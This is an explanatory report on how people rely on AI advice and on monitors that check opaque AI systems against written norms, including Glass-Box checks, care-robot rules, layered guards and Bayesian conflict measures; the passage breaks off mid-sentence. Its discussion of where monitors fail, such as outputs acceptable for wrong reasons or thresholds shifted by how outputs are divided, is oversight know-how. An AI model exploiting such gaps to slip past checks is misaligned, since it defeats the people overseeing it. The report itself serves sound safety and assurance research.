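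Doctors also follow bad advice even when it comes with explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) recounts an experiment in which 457 clinicians used a biased model to diagnose acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points even with explanations, which didn't help them recognise the bias. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians trusted false diagnoses about half the time, and heatmaps led to the most errors.

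*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured reliance on correct and incorrect advice separately. With a language model's advice, 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model right, a supporting citation raised the rate of switching to the right answer from 34% to 77%. But when the physician was right and the model wrong, a citation lowered the rate of resisting the advice from 92% to 35%.

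If the citations caused both changes, they help only when the model is right often enough. Let p be the share of these disagreements in which the model is right. The citations then do more good than harm if

43p > 57(1 − p), or p > 0.57

The model probably met this condition, since advice improved the physicians' accuracy overall. But the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, and well-supported answers may have been more convincing in other ways.

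Some results are more encouraging. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites work by Senoner and colleagues, in which experts who saw highlighted image regions were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. Kraft and colleagues asked eight professional sleep scorers to mark brief awakenings in overnight recordings. Some of the AI assistance was what they call a "white box", which showed the model's confidence and a post-hoc explanation of a neural network. When the scorers marked a recording themselves and then used the AI as a check, this extra information improved their median performance by about 30% over the plain black box. As in the third flat-pricing experiment, they made their own judgement first. This took longer, though, and most scorers preferred to have help from the start. Kraft and colleagues also judged the scorers by the standard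 they had used to train the AI, which favours scorers who agree with the AI.

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics found errors "immediately glaring" when they could see the model's reasons. One nurse doubted that the model should give uric acid so much weight. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes clinicians who studied a graph of a model's predictions for an infant and overruled the model's estimate of a 76% risk of cerebral palsy. Both studies show that clinicians are willing to disagree with a model they can inspect, but neither measures how often the clinicians were right to disagree.

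### Contesting a decision

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) asked 400 French adults to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. A quarter received no explanation. Another quarter saw a transparent points system, which listed the points for each fact and the total needed for approval. The rest received an explanation of a neural network's decision, either as Shapley values or as a counterfactual giving the loan amount and duration that would have reversed it.

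The participants rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 and then answered two test questions on each topic. One question was whether they would have a better chance if they asked for €3,500 or €1,000. The right answer was €3,500, which few people would guess.

| | No explanation | Points system | Shapley values | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I could change my request to get the loan" (1–7) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
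| Correct answers about changing it (0–2) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| "I could predict another decision" (1–7) | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Correct predictions (0–2) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Shapley values made people feel more capable on both topics but hardly changed their scores. Counterfactuals helped people change their request but made them worse at predicting the effect of other facts. The points system improved both scores, the clearest success for a transparent model in these experiments. However, people who saw Shapley values scored highest when asked whether a fact had counted for or against them (1.52, compared with 1.36 for the points system). People's confidence often rose when their ability did not, so ratings alone are poor evidence.

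Contesting a refusal differs from changing a request because the applicant has to show that the bank used a false fact or an unacceptable rule. John-Mathews didn't test this. He was preparing a second study, with 400 more people, to find out whether explanations expose discrimination by an algorithm that refuses applicants because they are women.

### Developers and auditors

Defenders of transparent models can reply that these experiments test the wrong people. Bell and colleagues' participants spent about ten minutes on the survey questions, whereas a developer or auditor may study one model for weeks, looking for faults that affect thousands of cases. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) similarly distinguishes engineers, who debug a system, from end users, who accept or override its outputs.

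The flat-pricing experiments themselves offer some support for this reply. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design a flat that would fool their model because they could read the $350,000 weight for bathrooms. They note that finding such a case would have been harder with a black box. The participants saw the same number and mostly failed to act on it, but they were pricing one flat after another, while the researchers were looking for a weakness. Doctors also found the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model by inspecting it. Neither case had a comparison group that searched an opaque model for the same length of time, so they show that inspection can work but not how much transparency adds.

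There is little controlled evidence on this kind of work. Furby and colleagues describe an experiment in which people repaired a model after its data had changed, using its concepts to choose which ones to remove. Their choices worked better than random removal and only slightly worse than retraining. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports a study in which 36 people with different backgrounds examined a system that builds machine-learning models automatically. Only the machine-learning experts came to understand its learning process better, so an auditor without that training may gain much less from access to a model's internals.

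## How can a readable model of expected behaviour check an opaque system?

People often overlook a model's mistakes even when they can read its formula, so it makes sense to let a program do some of the checking. Someone first has to specify acceptable behaviour precisely enough for the program to test for it.

### Turning fairness into a test

Aler Tubella and colleagues divide the Glass-Box approach into an interpretation stage, which turns a value into testable requirements, and an observation stage, in which a monitor checks the system against them. In their mortgage example, fairness becomes a requirement like this:

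1. *Value.* The bank should divide costs and benefits in a way that everyone involved can accept.
2. *Perspective.* Fairness between bank and customer means that the bank avoids a high risk of losing its money and that customers get mortgages they can afford. Fairness between customers means that people in comparable situations get the same decision. Fairness over time means that the bank doesn't change its policy overnight without warning.
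3. *Norm.* From the first perspective, the bank should grant a mortgage if the monthly payments are less than 30% of the customer's expected income.
4. *Requirement.* Whenever the payment is below 0.3 × income, the system's output must not be "refuse".

For a customer who earns €4,000 a month, the limit is €1,200. If the system refuses her a mortgage with payments of €1,000, it breaks the requirement. If the payments are €1,500, it can grant or refuse the mortgage, because the requirement only forbids refusing affordable ones.

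The other perspectives need their own norms. For fairness between customers, Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest that people in the same five-year age bracket should get the same decision if their monthly incomes differ by at most $100 and their loans by at most $5,000. They offer these norms as illustrations, not as the best ones, and the two don't combine well. Suppose people in one age bracket apply for the same loan, with monthly incomes spaced $100 apart from $2,000 to $8,000. If the richest applicant can afford the loan, the bank must grant it. It must then also lend to the next richest, and so on down to the poorest.

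Values can also conflict. In another of the paper's examples, a couple applying for a mortgage are expecting a baby and plan to work part-time, which would cut their income to 75% of its current level. If they earn €4,000 a month and would pay €1,100 of it towards the mortgage, the payments would take 27.5% of their current income and 36.7% of their reduced income. The bank would like to know their plans, but the couple may regard them as private. The norm that customers disclose only what they tell the tax agency is a compromise between the two values, and under it the bank's calculation does not take the baby into account.

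### The "counts as" rule

Each step from a concrete fact to a more abstract one has the form "X counts as Y in context C". According to *Formal Models Needed?!*, Virginia Dignum's slides on the approach, such a statement is true if "X implies Y" follows from the assumptions of C by ordinary propositional logic. This means that Y is true in every possible case where X and all the assumptions of C are true.

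Suppose the bank's context contains two assumptions:

payment below 30% → affordable

affordable and granted → fair to the customer

A program checks whether "payment below 30% and granted" counts as "fair to the customer" by searching for a counterexample, which would be a granted mortgage with payments below 30% that is unfair. None exists, because the first assumption makes such a mortgage affordable and the second makes granting an affordable mortgage fair. The statement is therefore true in this context. It would fail at a bank in another country that set the limit at 25%, because a mortgage with payments of 27% could be unaffordable there. Dignum notes that standard logic software can answer such questions in reasonable time.

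The implication runs only one way, so it shows that granting the mortgage was fair, but not that refusing it would have been unfair. To flag a refusal, the bank must also assume that refusing an affordable mortgage is unfair. The logic also can't show whether the assumptions are sensible. *Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022) objects that measurable requirements limit the approach to technical compliance, although AI systems operate among people and institutions. For example, the 30% rule can't detect a bank employee who discourages some customers from applying.

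### Checking the decisions

A monitor can enforce a norm only if a computer can check it at any moment with the time and resources available. The 30% rule is easy to check, but the rule about comparable customers takes much more computation. A bank with 10,000 past decisions may have to compare each new application with all of them, and somebody has to define "comparable" first. That definition can introduce bias. If the bank compares expected income over ten years instead of two, it favours people with permanent jobs.

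Aler Tubella and colleagues left the technical implementation to future work, so their paper contains no evidence of how many bad decisions a glass box would catch. A real dispute shows that checking outputs can at least be useful. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) describes how Lufthansa's pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after a competitor, Air Berlin, went bankrupt. Lufthansa first responded that the algorithm had acted autonomously, which the German competition authority considered irrelevant. The authority cleared Lufthansa because the airline could show that customers had booked the cheaper seats and that each price tier was comparable with previous years.

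The paper turns these two points into norms that a program could check. Cheaper tiers must be full before the airline opens more expensive ones, and a tier's prices must stay within 30% of its average on the same route and day over the previous five years. If that average is €200, any price between €140 and €260 is acceptable. The check requires detailed records of prices and bookings, but no explanation of the algorithm. An explanation would describe how the algorithm reached a price, but someone would still have to compare this with the law.

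To save money, an airline could run the check only when a customer contests a price. A hospital can't wait for a complaint about a penicillin prescription, because the patient may already have taken the drug. The approach works best where the regulations are clear and concern the system's own behaviour. If a norm depends on many facts about the outside world, the monitor needs access to those facts too.

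### Usual behaviour and required behaviour

Onnes describes the monitoring of AI systems in more general terms, with four main parts:

- The *target system* is the real process that the AI system imitates or predicts, such as doctors choosing treatments.
- The *AI system* is a statistical model trained on data from that process.
- The *prescriptions* are what people expect of the AI system in a particular setting, such as a hospital's protocols.
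- The *monitor* flags any output that doesn't conform to the prescriptions.

People decide what is acceptable when they write the prescriptions, and the monitor only applies them. Learning the expected behaviour from data would take less work, but Onnes argues that this would produce another model of the target system, much like the one inside the AI system. The monitor needs information that the AI system lacks.

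This invented example shows how descriptive and normative models can differ. A hospital ward's protocol requires an allergy test before anyone with a penicillin allergy label receives penicillin, but doctors routinely skip the test if the label records only a mild childhood rash. In 100 recent cases of this kind, they gave penicillin immediately in 90 and tested first in 10. The hospital builds a descriptive model from these records and a normative model from the protocol. Each model flags any recommendation to which it gives a probability below 0.2.

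| The AI system recommends | Descriptive model | Normative model |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin immediately | 0.90, no flag | 0.02, flag |
| An allergy test first | 0.10, flag | 0.98, no flag |

An AI system trained on the same ward's records would probably learn to recommend skipping the test, which breaks the protocol. The normative model would flag this recommendation, but the descriptive model would flag only one that follows the protocol.

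The doctors may be right, since most penicillin allergy labels are wrong. A flag from the normative model shows only that a recommendation conflicts with the protocol, and the hospital may decide to change the protocol. The descriptive model can also catch other problems. If a software update made the AI system recommend a drug that nobody on the ward uses, the descriptive model would flag the recommendation even if no protocol mentioned the drug.

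Ordinary anomaly detection is descriptive. A bank looking for credit-card fraud models normal spending and investigates payments that don't fit. This works because fraud is rare and usually looks different from a customer's own purchases, but the method fails when the unacceptable behaviour is common, as on the ward. Onnes suggests keeping anomaly detection's methods for comparing a case with a model, but building the model from prescriptions for how the system should behave. Even then, a low probability isn't enough to justify a flag. If a record contains twenty independent yes-or-no facts, each as likely as not, every possible record has a probability below one in a million. One way to avoid this problem is to use conflict measures, which test whether the values within a case fit together.

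### Where the norms come from

Hospitals already have written protocols, but a new kind of machine may have none. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) propose a process, known as SLEEC, for writing such a protocol. They illustrate it with a prototype robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home.

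First, the developers list what the robot can perceive and do. Ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, regulators, developers and users then choose the principles that apply, such as respect for autonomy. Because a robot can't measure autonomy, they look for a proxy, something concrete that stands in for it. Here the proxy is the user's assent to a call for help, which the robot can obtain through speech recognition. Finally, they write rules with explicit exceptions:

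| When | The robot must | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| It is time for a meal | Tell the user within 10 minutes | If the user is busy, remind them later |
| The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None |
| The user is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If the user doesn't assent, make no call for 4 minutes |

Each rule seems reasonable, but a program that checks them together finds a conflict. Suppose the user falls at noon and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01. The second rule requires a call by 12:03, while the third forbids one until 12:04. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. The robot has two minutes to respond to the alarm, so it would still have time to call after the ban ends.

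Another program finds that the third rule is too restrictive, because the robot would not call for help if the user were unconscious and so unable to assent. The revised rule bans the call only if the user is responsive and doesn't assent. The robot then needs a new ability to check whether the user is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether anyone answers.

Developers can check a formal model of the robot's design against the rules, which can then act as guardrails while the robot runs. In one example, the check revealed that a robot programmed to finish its current task before responding to a fall would respond too late. This check covers the design, but not the neural networks that recognise a person on the floor. Calinescu and colleagues also accept that stakeholders may fail to agree on the rules, in which case the project would be cancelled. Their paper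 doesn't measure how well the rules work in people's homes, so it shows that the process can find flaws in norms, but not yet that it makes robots safer.

### Right outputs for wrong reasons

The main objection to all these methods is that only the checker is readable. An opaque system can give an acceptable output for a bad reason, and the checker will accept it.

Suppose a bank's system refuses an applicant whose payments would take 35% of her income. The 30% rule permits the refusal, but the monitor cannot detect whether the system refused her because of the payments or because of her surname. A norm that compares many similar applicants might reveal a pattern of refusals by surname, but only if somebody has thought to look for it. Even then, the norm wouldn't show why the system refused this applicant.

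Bad reasons also make future errors more likely. A treatment system might avoid penicillin for allergic patients only because it recognises the layout of records from an allergy clinic. Its recommendations are acceptable until the clinic changes its forms. The monitor would then flag any recommendation of penicillin for a patient with an allergy in the chart, but it would give no warning if the system relied on the same shortcut for something that no rule covers. A developer who could read the model might have found the shortcut before it caused harm.

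Aler Tubella and colleagues reply that full transparency isn't always possible. A system may be too complex to explain, disclosure may cost too much or reveal trade secrets, and publishing the inputs may violate privacy. People and companies often make opaque decisions too, and society handles this with audits, contracts and monitoring. In a short version of the paper, they add that transparency should provide enough information for safe use and human accountability, rather than complete comprehension.

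This reply is convincing for systems that process images or free text, where no readable model performs as well. It is weaker for their own example, mortgage applications, which are mostly tables of meaningful numbers. Readable models lose little accuracy on this kind of data. If a bank can use a transparent model, it needs a better reason to choose a black box than the fact that transparency is sometimes impossible. The bank could also check its transparent model against a readable model of expected behaviour, since a transparent model can still break a norm.

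### Constraining a system instead of opening it

*AI and the path to envelopment* (Robbins, 2019) argues that opacity is acceptable if people constrain a machine well enough. It calls these constraints an "envelope", a robotics term for the space that a robot can reach. A dishwasher succeeds because it works in a closed box designed for the job, whereas a humanoid robot at the sink might scrub a non-stick pan with an abrasive brush or wash a tablet computer. To build an envelope, people need to know a machine's training data, possible inputs, possible outputs, function and operating boundaries, but not how it reaches its decisions.

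One of Robbins's examples is Cortis, an algorithm that analyses emergency calls for voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest. It has only two outputs, so people can consider every outcome in advance. A false alarm may send an ambulance unnecessarily. Robbins argues that a missed cardiac arrest leaves the caller no worse off than without the algorithm. This assumes that the operator ignores a negative result. In the experiments with doctors, people often followed incorrect advice, so an operator might stop asking questions that would have revealed the cardiac arrest.

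Robbins considers it unacceptable for an opaque algorithm to refuse someone a loan, because the applicant deserves an explanation. His case for constraint therefore supports putting a glass box around a system that classifies moles as malignant or benign, but not around the mortgage system of Aler Tubella and colleagues.

An envelope may also be too coarse. A hospital could restrict a treatment system to approved drugs and adult patients, but this envelope would still allow penicillin for an allergic adult. To exclude it, the hospital needs a rule that depends on the individual patient. Defining an envelope is even harder for general-purpose systems, because they accept almost any input and perform many functions. Robbins acknowledges that his requirements would rule out general AI, which in 2019 he did not expect soon.

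### Guards simpler than what they guard

Engineers who build aircraft and railway signals have a further reason for separate checks. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that safety-critical systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion uses. Testing alone can't establish this, because a tester would need about three billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident of such a rate. Engineers therefore also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They recommend trusting the AI system as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards, some of which engineers can verify by conventional methods.

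Suppose an AI system makes a dangerous recommendation in one case out of 100, and the guard misses one in 10,000 of these. A dangerous recommendation then gets through once in a million cases. This calculation doesn't require understanding the AI system, but the guard's miss rate has to hold for the errors the system actually makes. If the guard and the system misread the same ambiguous records, the guard will miss many more.

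A guard can stay simple only if the facts it needs are easy to extract. A few lines of code can find the penicillin allergy if it is in a fixed field of the patient's record, but the guard may need a neural network if the allergy appears only in a scanned letter from another hospital. The care robot has the same problem, because its readable rule about falls depends on a neural network to decide whether the user is responsive. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards for self-driving cars and many other machines need AI to perceive their surroundings. They suggest protecting those guards with further guards that are simpler or work differently, until engineers can fully verify the last layer.

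## How does a Bayesian network decide which outputs to flag?

A Bayesian network rarely gives an output zero probability. For an infected patient with an allergy, the invented hospital network gives penicillin a probability of 0.05, and a monitor has to decide whether that is low enough to flag. The monitor needs a measure to calculate for each case and a threshold to compare it with.

The most thorough check would compare all of the AI system's probabilities with the network's. Onnes points out that the usual measures for this, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, require running the system on every possible case or having full access to it. A monitor that works while the system runs has only the current input, the current output and the network.

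### Low probability

The simplest measure is the probability of the whole case, which statisticians call its likelihood. Onnes and colleagues cite Johansson and Falkman, who trained a Bayesian network on normal ship movements and flagged any movement whose probability was at or below a threshold. Experts have to choose this threshold by weighing the consequences of false alarms against those of missed anomalies.

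In the hospital network, a likelihood threshold can flag a correct recommendation and miss a doubtful one. Suppose the AI system correctly withholds penicillin from an infected patient with an allergy. This case has a probability of 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.038, which is low mainly because few patients have both an infection and an allergy. Giving penicillin to a patient with neither has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.054, although the hospital does this for only one such patient in ten. A threshold of 0.04 would flag only the first case.

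A threshold of 0.01 works better here, because giving penicillin to an infected, allergic patient has a probability of only 0.002, while correctly withholding it has a probability of 0.038. But this margin soon disappears as the network grows. Suppose the network also records a blood group that 2% of patients have and is irrelevant to treatment. Correctly withholding penicillin from an infected, allergic patient with this blood group now has a probability of 0.038 × 0.02 = 0.00076. Giving penicillin to an infected, allergic patient without it has a higher probability, 0.002 × 0.98 = 0.00196, so any threshold that flags this dangerous recommendation also flags the correct one.

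### Conflict among sensor readings

Finn Jensen and colleagues proposed this conflict measure in 1990:

confl(e₁, …, eₙ) = log [ Pr(e₁) × … × Pr(eₙ) / Pr(e₁, …, eₙ) ]

The numerator is the probability that the facts would occur together if they were independent. The denominator is the probability the network assigns to their occurring together. If the facts tend to occur together, the denominator is larger and the logarithm is negative. A positive value means the combination is less probable than it would be if the facts were independent, so zero is a natural threshold.

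For example, suppose a power plant's coal flow is low 1% of the time and its furnace is cool 1% of the time, mostly at the same moments. With natural logarithms, which all the figures below use, the conflict values are:

| Coal flow | Furnace | Share of the time | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Hot | 98.9% | −0.01 |
| Low | Cool | 0.9% | −4.50 |
| Low | Hot | 0.1% | 2.29 |

Low flow with a cool furnace is rare, but each reading makes the other more likely, so the conflict is strongly negative. Low flow with a hot furnace suggests a fault. A likelihood threshold of 1% would flag both combinations.

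Nielsen and Jensen (2005), in *Alert Systems for Production Plants*, applied this measure to a coal-fired power plant. Faults there were too rare to learn from, and the engineers struggled to specify the possible faults or how each would affect the sensors. Nielsen and Jensen therefore trained a network only on normal operation, using 9,600 snapshots of 87 readings each.

They then analysed recordings of two real faults before discussing them with the engineers. In the first, the conflict became positive at observation 1,136, and the engineers confirmed that the pipe carrying coal into the plant had clogged between observations 1,100 and 1,144. To trace the cause, a program removes whichever reading lowers the conflict most when taken out, and repeats this until the conflict falls below a set level. It picked out the sensor for the coal's water content. The pipe had no sensor, so the program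 could not have identified the blockage directly. In the second recording, of a faulty temperature sensor, the program picked out six signals, and the engineers agreed that four were relevant.

A negative total can hide a real conflict, however. If someone divides the readings into groups A and B, the total has three parts:

confl(all readings) = confl(within A) + confl(within B) + confl(between A and B)

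If the parts are −6, −5 and +3, the total is −8 and the monitor raises no flag, although the two groups contradict each other. This happened in Nielsen and Jensen's second test, on a simulated oil facility with 140 sensors, where the total stayed below zero through every leak and every loss of pump efficiency. Large faults caused visible jumps in the negative values, but small faults were much harder to see.

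### Conflict between input and output

An AI monitor has a narrower task than a fault detector. A patient may have an odd combination of symptoms, but this doesn't make the AI system's recommendation unacceptable. Onnes and colleagues regard conflict within the input as noise and subtract it. Let o be the output, i₁ to iₙ the separate inputs, and i all the inputs together. The conflict in the whole case is

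confl(o, i₁, …, iₙ) = log [ Pr(o) × Pr(i₁) × … × Pr(iₙ) / Pr(o, i) ]

and the conflict among the inputs alone is

confl(i₁, …, iₙ) = log [ Pr(i₁) × … × Pr(iₙ) / Pr(i) ]

Subtracting one logarithm from the other divides the fractions, so the separate input probabilities cancel. The remainder is the measure that they call IOconfl:

IOconfl(o, i) = log [ Pr(o) × Pr(i) / Pr(o, i) ]

The monitor calculates every probability within the current context c, such as "this patient has a penicillin allergy".

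An invented example shows why the subtraction matters. 20% of patients have a fever, 20% have a cough, and 12% have both. An AI system recommends a urine test. In the reference model, 40% of all patients should have this test, compared with 20% of those with both symptoms and 60% of those with a fever but no cough.

| Patient | Conflict among inputs | IOconfl | Jensen's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | −1.10 | 0.69 | −0.41 |
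| Fever, no cough | 0.69 | −0.41 | 0.29 |

With a threshold of zero, Jensen's measure flags the test for the patient whose symptoms support it but not for the patient whose symptoms count against it. IOconfl correctly flags the test only for the second patient.

Because Pr(o, i) equals Pr(i) × Pr(o given i), the formula has a simpler form:

IOconfl(o, i) = log [ Pr(o) / Pr(o given i) ]

The measure compares the output's probability before and after taking the input into account. Nielsen and Jensen used the same formula to find the sensor reading that contributed most to a conflict, with one reading in place of o and all the others in place of i. IOconfl in effect treats the AI system's output as a sensor reading that may be faulty.

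### The default threshold and the dynamic threshold

IOconfl uses Jensen's threshold of zero. A value above zero means only that the input makes the output less probable in the current context. Onnes and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be a good enough reason to flag the output.

In a follow-up paper, Onnes and colleagues propose a threshold that changes with the case. Their reasoning has four steps:

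1. The AI system returns whichever output it gives the highest probability. If there are r possible outputs, the highest probability is at least 1/r, since otherwise the probabilities could not add up to 1.
2. Suppose that the network and the AI system agree. The network then also gives this output a probability of at least 1/r for this input.
3. In that case, Pr(o) / Pr(o given i) can't be larger than r × Pr(o).
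4. A larger value therefore shows that the network and the AI system disagree, and the context may be the reason.

The monitor raises a flag if IOconfl exceeds log(r × Pr(o)), with Pr(o) calculated in the current context. This is the dynamic threshold.

Penicillin has two possible outputs, to recommend it or not, so r is 2. The table gives the results for an infected patient.

| Recommendation | Pr(o) | Pr(o given i) | IOconfl | Threshold of 0 | Dynamic threshold |
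|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin, no allergy | 0.42 | 0.90 | −0.76 | no flag | −0.17, no flag |
| No penicillin, no allergy | 0.58 | 0.10 | 1.76 | flag | 0.15, flag |
| Penicillin, allergy | 0.026 | 0.05 | −0.65 | no flag | −2.96, flag |
| No penicillin, allergy | 0.974 | 0.95 | 0.02 | flag | 0.67, no flag |

Both thresholds give sensible results for the patient without an allergy. For the patient with an allergy, the default threshold wrongly passes the recommendation to give penicillin and wrongly flags the recommendation to withhold it.

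The default threshold fails because the infection makes penicillin more probable even for allergic patients, from 0.026 to 0.05, so the output and the input don't conflict. The allergy makes penicillin unacceptable, but it lowers both probabilities, so comparing them hardly reflects it. If the monitor treated the allergy as part of the input, it would compare 0.05 with penicillin's overall probability of 0.381. IOconfl would then be 2.03, and the monitor would flag the recommendation at the default threshold. But it would still flag harmless changes, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 in the probability of an obviously correct treatment.

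### The prior cancels

The probability of the output before taking the input into account, Pr(o), is called the prior. It appears in both IOconfl and the dynamic threshold, so the rule for raising a flag simplifies:

log [ Pr(o) / Pr(o given i) ] > log [ r × Pr(o) ]

1 / Pr(o given i) > r

Pr(o given i) < 1/r

All these probabilities are conditional on the context c. The monitor therefore flags an output exactly when the network gives it less than an equal share of the probability for this input and context. Onnes and colleagues mention this condition while deriving the threshold but present the rule as a conflict measure with a moving threshold.

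The short version is easier to explain to a doctor. Penicillin has a probability of 0.05 for this patient, which is below the limit of 0.5, so the monitor raises a flag. This check doesn't require logarithms or a calculation of how common penicillin is among allergic patients. The proportions of patients with infections and allergies don't affect the result either, so an error in them could not change a flag. The amount by which IOconfl exceeds the threshold also depends only on r and Pr(o given i). For penicillin it is −0.65 − (−2.96), or about 2.3, which is the logarithm of 0.5/0.05.

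The dynamic rule is therefore a likelihood rule that applies only to the output. The monitor takes the patient's characteristics as given, so an unusual characteristic, such as the rare blood group, doesn't lower the result.

A doctor can also find which fact caused the flag by removing facts one at a time. Without the allergy status, the probability of penicillin for an infected patient rises from 0.05 to 0.815, so the allergy caused the flag. Larger networks need a more systematic method. Onnes and colleagues suggest adapting one from anomaly detection to explain which rule or protocol an output violates, but leave this to future work.

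### The number of outputs

The limit of 1/r depends on how the designers divide up the outputs. With only "penicillin" and "no penicillin", the limit is 0.5, so penicillin for the allergic patient, at 0.05, is flagged. If the designers replace "no penicillin" with a list of 24 other treatments, there are 25 outputs and the limit falls to 0.04. Penicillin is then no longer flagged, although its probability is still 0.05 and the risk to the patient is the same.

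Splitting an acceptable output can have the opposite effect. For an infected patient without an allergy, penicillin has a probability of 0.9. If the designers split it into three preparations with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, there are four outputs and the limit is 0.25. The monitor then flags the last two preparations, even if the protocol allows all three.

With exactly two outputs, the monitor flags whichever one the network gives a probability below 0.5. It therefore works like a second recommendation system that raises a flag whenever it disagrees with the first. This seems to conflict with a remark by Onnes and colleagues that a normative model isn't designed to predict the output. Sometimes a protocol permits two treatments but ranks one higher. If the network gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to reflect that ranking, the monitor flags the lower-ranked treatment, even though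 the protocol permits it.

The rule can't reject every option either, because at least one output always has a probability of 1/r or more. Even if all the drugs on the list are dangerous for a patient, the monitor passes at least one of them. Designers can avoid this by adding "none of these" as an output, which changes r again.

Because the rule reduces to a single probability, a hospital could set the limit directly, for example by flagging any treatment with a probability below 0.1, however many treatments are on the list. Onnes and colleagues conclude that the right measure and threshold depend on the field and on the costs of false and missed warnings. The value 1/r comes from the assumption that the AI system always returns its most probable output, and it does not account for either cost. The assumption fails for a language model that chooses its words partly at random, since the model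 may return an answer to which it gives a very low probability.

### A test on a heart-disease network

Onnes and colleagues compared the methods on CHILD, an existing Bayesian network for making a preliminary diagnosis of heart disease in newborns from information that doctors report by telephone. Experts at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London supplied the network's medical knowledge.

The researchers divided its variables into four groups:

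- The *output* is the disease.
- The *inputs* are four reports, on grunting, carbon dioxide, the chest X-ray and enlargement of the heart's left ventricle.
- The *context variables* are the baby's age, in three bands, and whether the baby lacked oxygen at birth (birth asphyxia).
- The other 13 variables remain *hidden*.

They had no real AI system to monitor, so they simulated one from the same network by averaging over every variable except the inputs and the output. It gives the most probable disease for each of the 40 possible combinations of reports, without using the baby's age or whether there was asphyxia. They then ran each of these 40 diagnoses through the monitor in all six contexts, for a total of 240 cases.

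| Method | Cases flagged | Diagnoses flagged in at least one context | Diagnoses flagged in all six contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen's measure, threshold 0 | 28 | 10 | 2 |
| IOconfl, threshold 0 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| IOconfl, dynamic threshold | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The methods mostly flagged different cases. Of the 38 cases with at least one flag, only six had flags from more than one method, and one had flags from all three. Replacing the default threshold with the dynamic one therefore removes the weaker warnings but also adds some that the default threshold misses, as with penicillin.

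One combination of reports, which includes a patchy, asymmetrical X-ray, led the simulated system to diagnose Fallot, a heart defect. Jensen's measure flagged this diagnosis in every context, while IOconfl with the default threshold never did, so the conflict Jensen's measure detected must have been among the reports. With the dynamic threshold, IOconfl flagged the diagnosis only for babies under three days old with birth asphyxia. Onnes and colleagues conclude that doctors should question the diagnosis for those babies, even though the reports point to it.

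They also conclude that the dynamic threshold successfully responds to context, but the design of the experiment guarantees part of this result. The simulated system's probability for a diagnosis is a weighted average of the network's probabilities in the six contexts. For the diagnosis the system chose, this average is at least 1/r, so the network's probability must reach 1/r in at least one context. The dynamic rule therefore could never have flagged a diagnosis in all six. With a real AI system, the rule could flag a diagnosis in all six, which would mean that the system and the network disagree whatever the context.

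The experiment can't show whether any of the flags were right, because Onnes and colleagues had no correct answers to compare them with. They say a proper assessment would need a paediatric cardiologist and a judgement on the quality of CHILD itself. Five in 240 is also not an estimate of how often a hospital would see a flag, because the test weighted every combination equally, however rare it is among real babies.

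CHILD is also closer to a descriptive model than to a normative one, because it represents how diseases, ages and symptoms are related, not what a hospital protocol requires. The experiment shows that the arithmetic works on a network of 20 variables and that the choice of threshold matters, but it doesn't test whether a network of norms can catch violations of those norms.

### Building the normative network

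That test requires a normative network, and the group turned next to the problem of building one. In slides from 2023, Onnes and colleagues describe their current research as translating expectations of acceptable behaviour into a Bayesian network. Renooij, one of the three researchers, lists two later conference papers with Onnes in *Publications*, both on constructing networks, and no further conference paper on IOconfl.

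Onnes's thesis doesn't seem to have been published. The Utrecht University staff page *A.T. (Annet) Onnes MSc* describes a doctoral project on monitoring AI systems that ran from September 2020 to September 2025. Renooij's *Projects* lists thesis titles and graduation dates for former students, but has neither for Onnes.

The earlier of the two papers, *Extending Idioms for Bayesian Network Construction with Qualitative Constraints* (Onnes, Dastani and colleagues, 2024), deals with reusable building blocks called idioms. An idiom is a small graph for a common pattern of reasoning, with a description in words. For example, lung cancer and coronary artery disease can each cause chest pain. If a patient has chest pain, both diseases become more probable. If doctors then confirm lung cancer, it accounts for the pain, and coronary artery disease should become less probable again. Statisticians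 call this "explaining away".

The graph alone doesn't guarantee this pattern. The paper compares two networks with identical graphs, in which 20% of patients have lung cancer and 25% have coronary artery disease. Only the probabilities of chest pain differ:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pain with both diseases | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Pain with lung cancer only | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Pain with artery disease only | 0.35 | 0.70 |
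| Pain with neither | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| *Artery disease, given pain* | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| *Artery disease, given pain and lung cancer* | 0.35 | 0.29 |

In the first network, confirming lung cancer makes artery disease more probable, the opposite of what the designers intended. Each entry looks reasonable by itself, so an expert reading down the column could easily miss the problem.

Onnes and colleagues propose attaching a constraint to the idiom. For explaining away, it is

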